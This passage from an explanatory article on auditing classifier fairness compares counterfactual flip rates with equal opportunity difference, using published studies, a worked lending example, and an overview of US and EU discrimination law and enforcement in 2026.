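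After averaging, the same rule applies to everyone, so any remaining gap between the groups is a composition gap. Arévalo and Oliva tested three types of model, with sex as the protected attribute in Adult, race in COMPAS and age in German Credit. They report the demographic parity difference and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, but not the equal opportunity difference. The table gives accuracy in percent and the size of each gap in percentage points. A minus sign means the gap changed direction.

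| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Average of the two error-rate gaps | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 84.6 → 84.3 | 9.6 → −0.8 | 18.7 → 11.6 |
| Adult, random forest | 84.1 → 84.5 | 8.5 → 7.9 | 19.3 → 18.4 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 86.9 → 86.8 | 7.3 → 4.7 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 66.6 → 66.5 | 20.3 → 13.1 | 23.6 → 16.3 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 66.2 → 65.5 | 14.9 → 10.1 | 18.3 → 13.4 |
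| COMPAS, XGBoost | 66.2 → 65.6 | 15.0 → 11.0 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 → 73.8 | 9.6 → 3.2 | 10.7 → 5.1 |
| German Credit, random forest | 75.5 → 75.4 | 4.4 → 2.2 | 6.0 → 4.3 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 74.8 → 74.9 | 5.3 → 2.0 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Both gaps shrank in all nine cases, but 47% to 95% of the demographic parity difference remained. On COMPAS, 69% to 78% remained, somewhat less than the five sixths that Barach's figures imply for another logistic regression. Accuracy changed by at most 0.63 points. Equalized-odds post-processing of the same nine models brought the average error-rate gap within 2.2 points of zero but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

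Men and women may still have different true positive rates under logistic regression on Adult, even though the average gap is near zero. The published averages include negative values, so they evidently keep the sign of each gap, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

The figures for this model are also inconsistent. An ordinary logistic regression has one coefficient for sex, so swapping the entry from one sex to the other moves every score in the same direction, and the averaged score lies between the original and swapped scores. The demographic parity difference after averaging must therefore lie between the differences with the true and swapped entries. Arévalo and Oliva report 18.7 points with the true entries and 17.8 with the swapped entries, but 11.6 after averaging. Either one of these figures is wrong or the calculation differed from the description.

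Arévalo and Oliva also state a theorem that the equalized odds difference after averaging is at most half the average change in score when the attribute changes. The theorem is false. An unaware model's score doesn't change with the attribute, so the bound is zero and averaging has no effect, yet the bank with one income threshold still has a gap of 30 points. One step of the proof replaces a difference between two groups with a difference between two versions of the same person. They suggest using the bound to certify compliance with fairness rules, but doing so would certify every unaware model as free of group gaps.

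They also conclude that averaging can only reduce existing disparities. But the bank that lowered its threshold for women has no equal opportunity difference, and averaging would create one.

### Eight corrections tested on both measures

Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained one neural network on each of four datasets. They measured a group gap, the demographic parity difference, before and after nine corrections, and a column-swap flip rate for eight of them. The ninth deletes the protected attribute, so there is no column to swap. The table shows both measures before any correction.

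| Dataset and protected attribute | Demographic parity difference (points) | Column-swap flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 24.9 | 10.3% |
| Adult, race | 11.9 | 11.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 22.7 | 7.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.1 | 2.8% |
| German Credit, sex | 3.1 | 7.8% |
| German Credit, age | 9.5 | 15.0% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.7 | 1.4% |

The two measures rank these seven cases very differently. In Adult, changing race flips slightly more predictions than changing sex, but the equal opportunity difference for race is less than half as large. The rank correlation is 0.07, although seven cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The German Credit network was only 63.3% accurate, compared with 70% for accepting everyone in the full dataset.

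Combinations of two attributes, such as sex and race together, bring the number of cases to ten. Reweighing, which changes only the training data, reduced the group gap in all ten but raised the flip rate in eight. It gives each training example the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\ Y=y)}$$

so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. In Adult, each high-earning woman counts 2.19 times and each high-earning man 0.79 times. Men still have more of the other features that predict high earnings. The model can therefore fit the weighted data best by giving women a higher score than men with the same features, which would narrow the gap and cause flips. This is probably why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

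The three post-processing methods also increased flips. The average increase was 24% for equalized-odds post-processing, 19% for a version designed to keep scores calibrated, and more than 18% for reject option classification. Zhang and Sun do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. The first two methods change some decisions at random, so part of their increase may come from separate random draws for the original and counterfactual records.

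Reject option classification accepts people from the disadvantaged group whose predictions are uncertain and rejects such people from the other group, so group alone determines these decisions. It raised the flip rate in all ten cases and reduced the group gap in seven. In Arévalo and Oliva's tests on Adult, it turned an average error-rate gap of 7 to 10 points into one of about 10 points in the opposite direction.

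Corrections that change the training process did better on both measures. One, which adds a limit on the group gap to the training objective, reduced both the gap and the flip rate in eight of the ten cases. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains the model so that a second network cannot infer a person's group from its predictions. It reduced flips for every attribute in Adult and German Credit. Unlike a new threshold, these methods can change how the model uses proxy features, so they can shrink the composition gap itself.

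The results come from a single random seed, and some need checking. The group gap grew in 18 of the 90 combinations of a case and a correction. On COMPAS, three corrections, including the one that limits the group gap, lowered accuracy by more than 40% from 72.7%. That leaves accuracy below 50%, whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Accuracy that low in a yes-or-no classifier often means the labels are reversed.

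### Training for one notion and testing the other

Kenfack and colleagues compared two tabular foundation models, FairPFN and their own FairTFM. Such models learn from many artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. FairPFN is designed for counterfactual fairness and learned from tables that causal models had generated with biased and fair outcomes. FairTFM is designed for group fairness. It has a second output that predicts the protected attribute, and training adjusts the shared part of the network to make that prediction fail. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this adjustment.

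The table gives averages over the 120 census tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference (points) | Demographic parity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six uncorrected models | 71.6% to 77.1% | 9.3 to 10.0 | 10.6 to 12.1 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 72.9% | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda = 10$ | 71.1% | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda = 25$ | 68.8% | 2.5 | 5.9 |

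The strongest version of FairTFM has a much smaller equal opportunity difference than FairPFN at almost the same accuracy. FairPFN has the smallest demographic parity difference, about 60% below that of the uncorrected models, but it reduces equal opportunity difference by less than a third. This fits the theory that counterfactual fairness leads to equal opportunity only with an extra assumption about the label.

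The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the two notions of fairness. It also covers only one direction, since Kenfack and colleagues did not measure flip rates. FairTFM has a column-swap flip rate of zero by design, because it is not given the protected attribute of the person whose label it predicts, but causal or matched flips are still possible.

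On 12 further tasks from datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, FairPFN had an equal opportunity difference of 4.3 points at 73.7% accuracy, and FairTFM with $\lambda = 10$ had a difference of 2.5 points at 73.4% accuracy. For FairTFM, the study reports identical values for the equal opportunity and equalized odds differences on these tasks. If this is a copying error, the true equal opportunity difference is even smaller, because it can't exceed the equalized odds difference.

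Training a model to meet a fairness measure does not guarantee the best result on that measure. On the same 12 tasks, an uncorrected XGBoost model had an equal opportunity difference of 8.5 points. Constraining equal opportunity during training lowered the difference to 7.0 at best, while constraining demographic parity lowered it to 5.4 at best.

*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* describes a method that instead trains for individual fairness, by penalizing predictions that change with the protected attribute. For each person, the method builds a second record, keeping the features that the attribute does not affect, changing those that a stated policy allows to vary, and suppressing forbidden proxies. The penalty cut flip rates by up to 98% compared with other methods on credit, health and criminal justice data, without lowering accuracy. However, reducing flips does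 not necessarily narrow the gap between groups, as Jung and colleagues found with a similar penalty in their face experiments.

### The same decision for different reasons

A lender could approve two similar applicants for different reasons, one for her credit score and income and the other for his employment history and collateral. Neither an equal opportunity difference nor a flip rate would show this, because the decisions match. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, test for such differences by pairing each applicant with the most similar member of the other group who has the same label. They judge similarity only by financial features such as income and debt, and can discard pairs that are too dissimilar.

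They then calculate how much each feature contributed to the two scores with a method called integrated gradients. For an applicant $x$ and a reference applicant $r$, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$c_j = (x_j - r_j)\,\bar{s}_j$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the average rate at which the score rises with feature $j$ along the straight line from $r$ to $x$. In a linear model, this rate is the feature's weight.

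Both applicants in a pair need the same reference. Suppose a model adds one point per thousand dollars of income, and the applicants earn 60,000 and 62,000 dollars. If the references are their groups' average incomes of 50,000 and 55,000 dollars, income contributes 10 points for the first applicant and 7 for the second, although the model scores income the same way for both. If the reference is 50,000 dollars for both, income contributes 10 and 12 points.

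On German Credit, Adult and US mortgage data, models that met outcome-based fairness criteria still showed substantial differences in these contributions between matched applicants. Popoola and Sheppard reduced the differences by penalising them during training, which modestly lowered performance. Some of the differences may come from imperfect matches. In the income example, a 2-point difference remains even though the model uses one weight for everyone. An auditor can estimate how much comes from imperfect matches by also pairing applicants with similar members of their own group.

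### How each correction affects the two measures

In the table, "flips" are column-swap flips, and "proved" includes effects that follow directly from how a correction works. "Unknown" means none of the studies named above gives a figure.

| Correction | Equal opportunity difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the protected attribute | Equals the composition gap (proved); 9.3 to 10.0 points on average for models without the attribute (measured) | Zero (proved); causal flips can increase (proved by example) |
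| One threshold per group | Zero on the data used to set the thresholds (proved) | At least as large among qualified women as the composition gap under the men's rule (proved) |
| Two thresholds per group with a lottery | Zero on the data used to set the thresholds (proved) | Rose by 24% on average (measured) |
| Reject option classification | Unknown; demographic parity difference fell in 7 of 10 cases (measured) | Rose in 10 of 10 cases (measured) |
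| Averaging over both values | Equals the composition gap under the averaged rule (proved); size unknown | Zero (proved) |
| Reweighing the training data | Unknown; demographic parity difference fell in 10 of 10 cases (measured) | Rose in 8 of 10 cases (measured) |
| Limit on the group gap in training | Fell from 8.5 points to as little as 5.4 for XGBoost (measured); demographic parity difference fell in at least 8 of 10 cases (measured) | Fell in at least 8 of 10 cases (measured) |
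| Pretraining for counterfactual fairness (FairPFN) | 6.9 points (measured) | Unknown |
| Pretraining for group fairness (FairTFM) | 2.5 to 6.5 points, depending on $\lambda$ (measured) | Zero (proved); causal and matched flips unknown |
| Penalty for flips in training | Unknown | Fell by up to 98% for flips that also change permitted features (measured) |

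## Deciding which measure to rely on

A correction can improve one measure and leave the other unchanged or worse, so an auditor who relies on the wrong measure may approve a fix that doesn't address the problem people raised. People who ask whether a model discriminates may be asking any of three questions.

| Question | Measure | What the measure cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the entry for sex or race? | Column-swap flip rate | Whether proxy features produce the same result. The rate is zero for every unaware model. |
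| Do qualified people in one group lose out more often? | Equal opportunity difference | Why they lose out, whether the labels are right, or how the model treats unqualified people |
| Would this person have received a different decision in another group? | A causal or matched comparison for that person | A certain answer, because another causal model or another match can reverse it |

A rate for a whole population can't settle an individual complaint. If 2% of decisions flip, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

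### Reading the two measures together

Most auditors should compute both measures, because each combination of low and high results suggests a different cause. The table below uses the column-swap flip rate among qualified applicants, so both measures cover the same people. A result is "low" if its whole 95% interval lies below a limit the auditor set in advance for that measure, and "high" if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the limit, the auditor needs more data before choosing a cell.

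| | Low flip rate | High flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low equal opportunity difference** | Likely explanation: one rule for everyone, and qualified people in both groups have similar features. Next check: flips in the smaller group, and acceptance rates regardless of label, in case biased labels hide a gap. | Likely explanation: the model uses the attribute to offset a difference in features, often after a correction, or flips in opposite directions cancel. Next check: flips by direction within each group, and the composition gap. |
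| **High equal opportunity difference** | Likely explanation: proxy features, or errors in the labels. Next check: which features produce the gap, and a causal or matched flip rate. | Likely explanation: the entry for sex or race lowers one group's scores. Next check: the split into flips and composition gap under both base rules, then a retrained model without the entry. |

In the bottom right cell, the direction of the flips affects whether deleting the sex column would narrow the gap. Suppose the true positive rate is 10 points higher for men than for women, but changing qualified women's recorded sex to "man" would lower their rate by 3 points. The model's use of sex then helps women, and applying the men's rule to everyone would widen the gap to 13 points.

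### One lender from first test to complaint

Suppose a lender approved every applicant during a trial year, so it knows who repaid. It trains a model on some of these loans, with sex as an input, and tests it on 3,300 others. Before the test, it sets limits of 5 percentage points for the equal opportunity difference and 1% for the flip rate.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Gain acceptance if sex is switched | Lose acceptance if sex is switched |
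|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 1,500 | 1,200 | 15 | 45 |
| Women who repaid | 1,000 | 700 | 40 | 10 |
| Men who defaulted | 500 | 150 | 4 | 10 |
| Women who defaulted | 300 | 75 | 6 | 2 |

Both measures are high. The true positive rates are 80% for men and 70% for women, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 6.5 to 13.5). Switching the recorded sex changes 110 of the 2,500 decisions on qualified people, a flip rate of 4.4% (3.6 to 5.2).

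The lender then splits the 10-point gap. The model would accept 730 of the 1,000 qualified women if their sex were entered as "man", so flips account for 3 points and the composition gap is the other 7. If the lender uses the women's rule as the base instead, flips account for 2 points and the composition gap is 8. Either way, most of the gap comes from features other than the sex entry.

After the lender deletes the column and retrains, no decision flips. The retrained model accepts 1,200 qualified men and 710 qualified women, which leaves a difference of 9 points (5.5 to 12.5). The model is now in the bottom left cell, so the lender looks for the features responsible for the difference. One input, months of unbroken employment, counts parental leave as a break, and the women in the data have taken much more parental leave than the men.

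The lender changes this input to count leave as employment and retrains the model. The third model accepts 79% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, and its overall accuracy is 75%, the same as the first model's. The difference has fallen to 4 points, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4, so the lender can't yet call it low. Cutting the margin of error to 1 point would require more than eleven times as many applicants.

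A woman whom the first model rejected asks whether it would have accepted her as a man. She scored 590, and the cut-off was 600. Changing her recorded sex to male raises her score to 594, which is still a rejection. But her parental leave lowered her score by another 15 points, so under a causal model in which a man in her position takes no leave, she would have scored 609 and been accepted. The lender can tell her that her recorded sex alone did not decide her case, but that her sex did if her leave counts as an effect of it.

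### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

This lender narrowed its gap by changing an input. A lender that instead lowered the cut-off for women would close the gap by creating counterfactual flips. Researchers disagree about whether such cases show a conflict between two principles or only between two measurements.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes the apparent conflict to how people apply the measures. Treating similar people alike requires deciding which similarities count, and that decision can already take disadvantage into account. Binns imagines a college that attributes a 100-point average shortfall in group A's SAT scores to adversity. The college could respond with a group measure, or it could include the 100 points in its definition of similarity, so that an applicant from A with 1500 counts as similar to one from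 B with 1600.

Suppose the college admits members of A with at least 1450 points and members of B with at least 1550. It admits an applicant from A with 1500. A column swap compares her with a member of B who also has 1500 and is rejected, so her decision flips. The adjusted comparison uses a member of B who has 1600 and is admitted, so her decision doesn't flip. A column-swap audit could therefore find many flips even though the college treats similar people alike by its own standard.

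Binns therefore gives a good reason not to take every column-swap flip as proof of unfairness, but the two numbers still disagree. The argument also depends on people accepting the 100-point figure. Because that figure is an average, the college gives too much to members of A who faced little adversity and too little to those who lost 200 points. Binns similarly argues, about individual fairness in general, that a model that gives the same result to everyone with the same features is still generalising about people.

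Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat the conflict as mathematical. If a trained model's scores depend on group, the smallest change to the scores that removes the dependence has to treat the groups differently, so a man and a woman who started with the same score end up with different ones. They count a column swap as one form of individual fairness, and this difference directly violates it if no variation in score is allowed.

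*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) examines when the two can coexist. It uses demographic parity as the group condition, so its results don't carry over directly to equal opportunity. The stricter of its two individual conditions is close to that of Dwork and colleagues, but multiplies the distance between two people by a constant $K$. The looser one requires only that people less than $\varepsilon$ apart get outcomes within $\delta$ of each other.

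Suppose men's credit scores are 10 points higher than women's throughout the range, and the groups are equally large. The correction with the smallest squared change in scores adds 5 points to every woman's score and subtracts 5 from every man's. A woman and a man who both scored 60 now score 65 and 55. The distance between them was zero, and $K$ times that distance is also zero for any $K$, so the correction fails the strict condition.

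The correction can still pass the looser condition. People who started less than 2 points apart end up at most 12 apart, so it passes with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 12$. If $\delta$ is only 7, the lender can apply half the correction and leave a gap of 5 points between the groups. Xu and Strohmer analyse compromises of this kind, which give up some parity for individual fairness.

Compromise is harder with accept-or-reject decisions than with scores. With a cut-off of 60, the full correction accepts women whose original score was at least 55 and men whose original score was at least 65. Anyone who scored at least 55 but below 65 is therefore accepted if female and rejected if male, however large $\delta$ was for the scores.

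The case for a real trade-off is therefore strong when the scores are fixed, but weaker when a lender can still change the model, as the employment input showed. Benítez-Peña and colleagues keep the original model fixed in their argument, so a conflict found after training doesn't prove no better model exists.

In another of Binns's examples, an employer adjusts a hiring model that favours men, and a man then misses out on an interview while women with very similar qualifications get one. If women's qualifications understate how well they would do the job, he may not have been as strong a candidate as they were. If the qualifications are accurate, he lost the interview because the employer was meeting a statistical target. The flip rate would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the employer needs evidence of how well men and women with the same qualifications do the job.

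### Why neither measure is a legal test

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without a legitimate reason). EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A flip rate cannot substitute for a test of disparate treatment, nor can an equal opportunity difference substitute for a test of disparate impact.

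A flip rate of zero doesn't show that a model complies with US credit rules. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use age if it meets statistical standards and doesn't count old age against an applicant. It may not use sex, race or any other protected attribute. The lender's first model uses sex, so it would break this rule even if sex had so little weight that no decision flipped.

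Deleting the column wouldn't guarantee compliance either, because the same regulation covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute. An unaware model could contain such a proxy and still have a flip rate of zero, and no measure of outcomes can establish what the lender intended.

A gap is only part of a disparate impact case. The equal opportunity difference measures the gap, but it does not show whether the lender has a legitimate reason for the rule behind it or whether another model would do the same job with less harm. Benítez-Peña and colleagues call the search for this "less discriminatory alternative" a guiding principle of responsible AI. For the lender, that search means comparing its second and third models rather than auditing only one of them.

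A court may also compare one group of people with another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, cite a 2007 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about Roma children whom Czech schools had placed in special education on the basis of tests. Roma children made up 50 to 90% of some classes, while Roma people were about 2% of the population. Such a comparison is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, because it doesn't use a label for who was "qualified".

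### Measures that accept existing inequality

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as stop new discrimination. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if it takes the inequality in the data as its baseline, and "bias transforming" if it doesn't. In their view, a company that relies on a bias-preserving measure for decisions about people may have to justify the result, which could count as indirect discrimination.

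By this reasoning, the equal opportunity difference is bias preserving. A classifier that reproduced the Adult labels perfectly would accept 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women, a gap of 19.5 points. Its equal opportunity difference would still be zero, because its true positive rate would be 100% for both groups. If it didn't use the sex column, its column-swap flip rate would be zero too. A causal flip rate could detect the inequality, but only if the causal model treats women's lower earnings as an effect of sex.

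Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 after the pandemic stopped students from sitting their A-level exams. It predicted grades partly from each school's past results, which held down the grades of strong students at weaker schools. The algorithm disproportionately affected students from ethnic minorities. With no exam results to serve as labels, an auditor could not have computed an equal opportunity difference in the usual way. If ethnicity was not an input, swapping its values would not have changed any predicted grades.

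Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for this reason. A lender who follows the recommendation must still decide how much of an existing difference to offset, which is hard because lending to people who can't repay may harm them. But the Adult example supports their warning that a model can pass an audit by reproducing past differences. An auditor can guard against this with little extra work by reporting acceptance rates for everyone alongside the two measures.

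### US enforcement in late 2026

The US federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB followed with a rule of 22 April 2026 on credit, which amended the regulation to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test". The regulation had recognised this test since 1977. Under it, a neutral lending criterion could be discriminatory because of its results.

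The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects found in some other discrimination laws, and that the old test rested on congressional reports instead of the statute. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026 and considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

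The rule now faces at least two lawsuits. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes that case as the second.

The Justice Department also rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Education Department dropped its rule in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had ended disparate-impact enforcement by August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry,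 2026).

However, agencies cannot repeal statutes. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under federal laws on employment (1971) and housing (2015), and the housing law also covers home financing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed changes to its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that the housing law would still offer protection if the regulation were rescinded, but that courts would be left to interpret the law and claims would be harder to bring.

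Some states are going in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, saying it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

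This is a legal version of the trade-off argument and has the same weakness. Separate cut-offs by race would make decisions depend on race, but a lender may be able to narrow a gap by changing a neutral input, as in the parental leave example. How often that works is an empirical question.

If a US lender's credit model has few counterfactual flips but a large equal opportunity difference, the lender's legal risk depends on the type of loan and the state. Under the CFPB's current rule, unequal effects alone don't make the model unlawful, but the lender could still face a claim if it uses the model for mortgages or in a state with its own disparate-impact rule.

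### The minimum report

Besides the details of test splits, seeds and thresholds listed earlier, an audit report needs enough information for a reader to recompute both measures and see what they leave out:

- The question that the audit answers.
- Both measures with their formulas and 95% intervals. Names alone are unreliable. Benítez-Peña and colleagues, for example, print the formula for the gap in true positive rates under "predictive parity", a term for comparing the share of accepted people who are qualified.
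- How the auditor built the counterfactual: which columns changed, whether the model receives the protected attribute, and the causal graph or distance measure, if any. For an unaware model, the report should add a causal or matched flip rate.
- The number of people, acceptances, flips towards acceptance and flips towards rejection, separately for each group and label. The four rows of the lender's table are enough for two groups.
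- The net flip effect and composition gap under both base rules, if the model receives the attribute.
- The number of people in each group whose label or group is missing, such as rejected applicants who never had a loan to repay.
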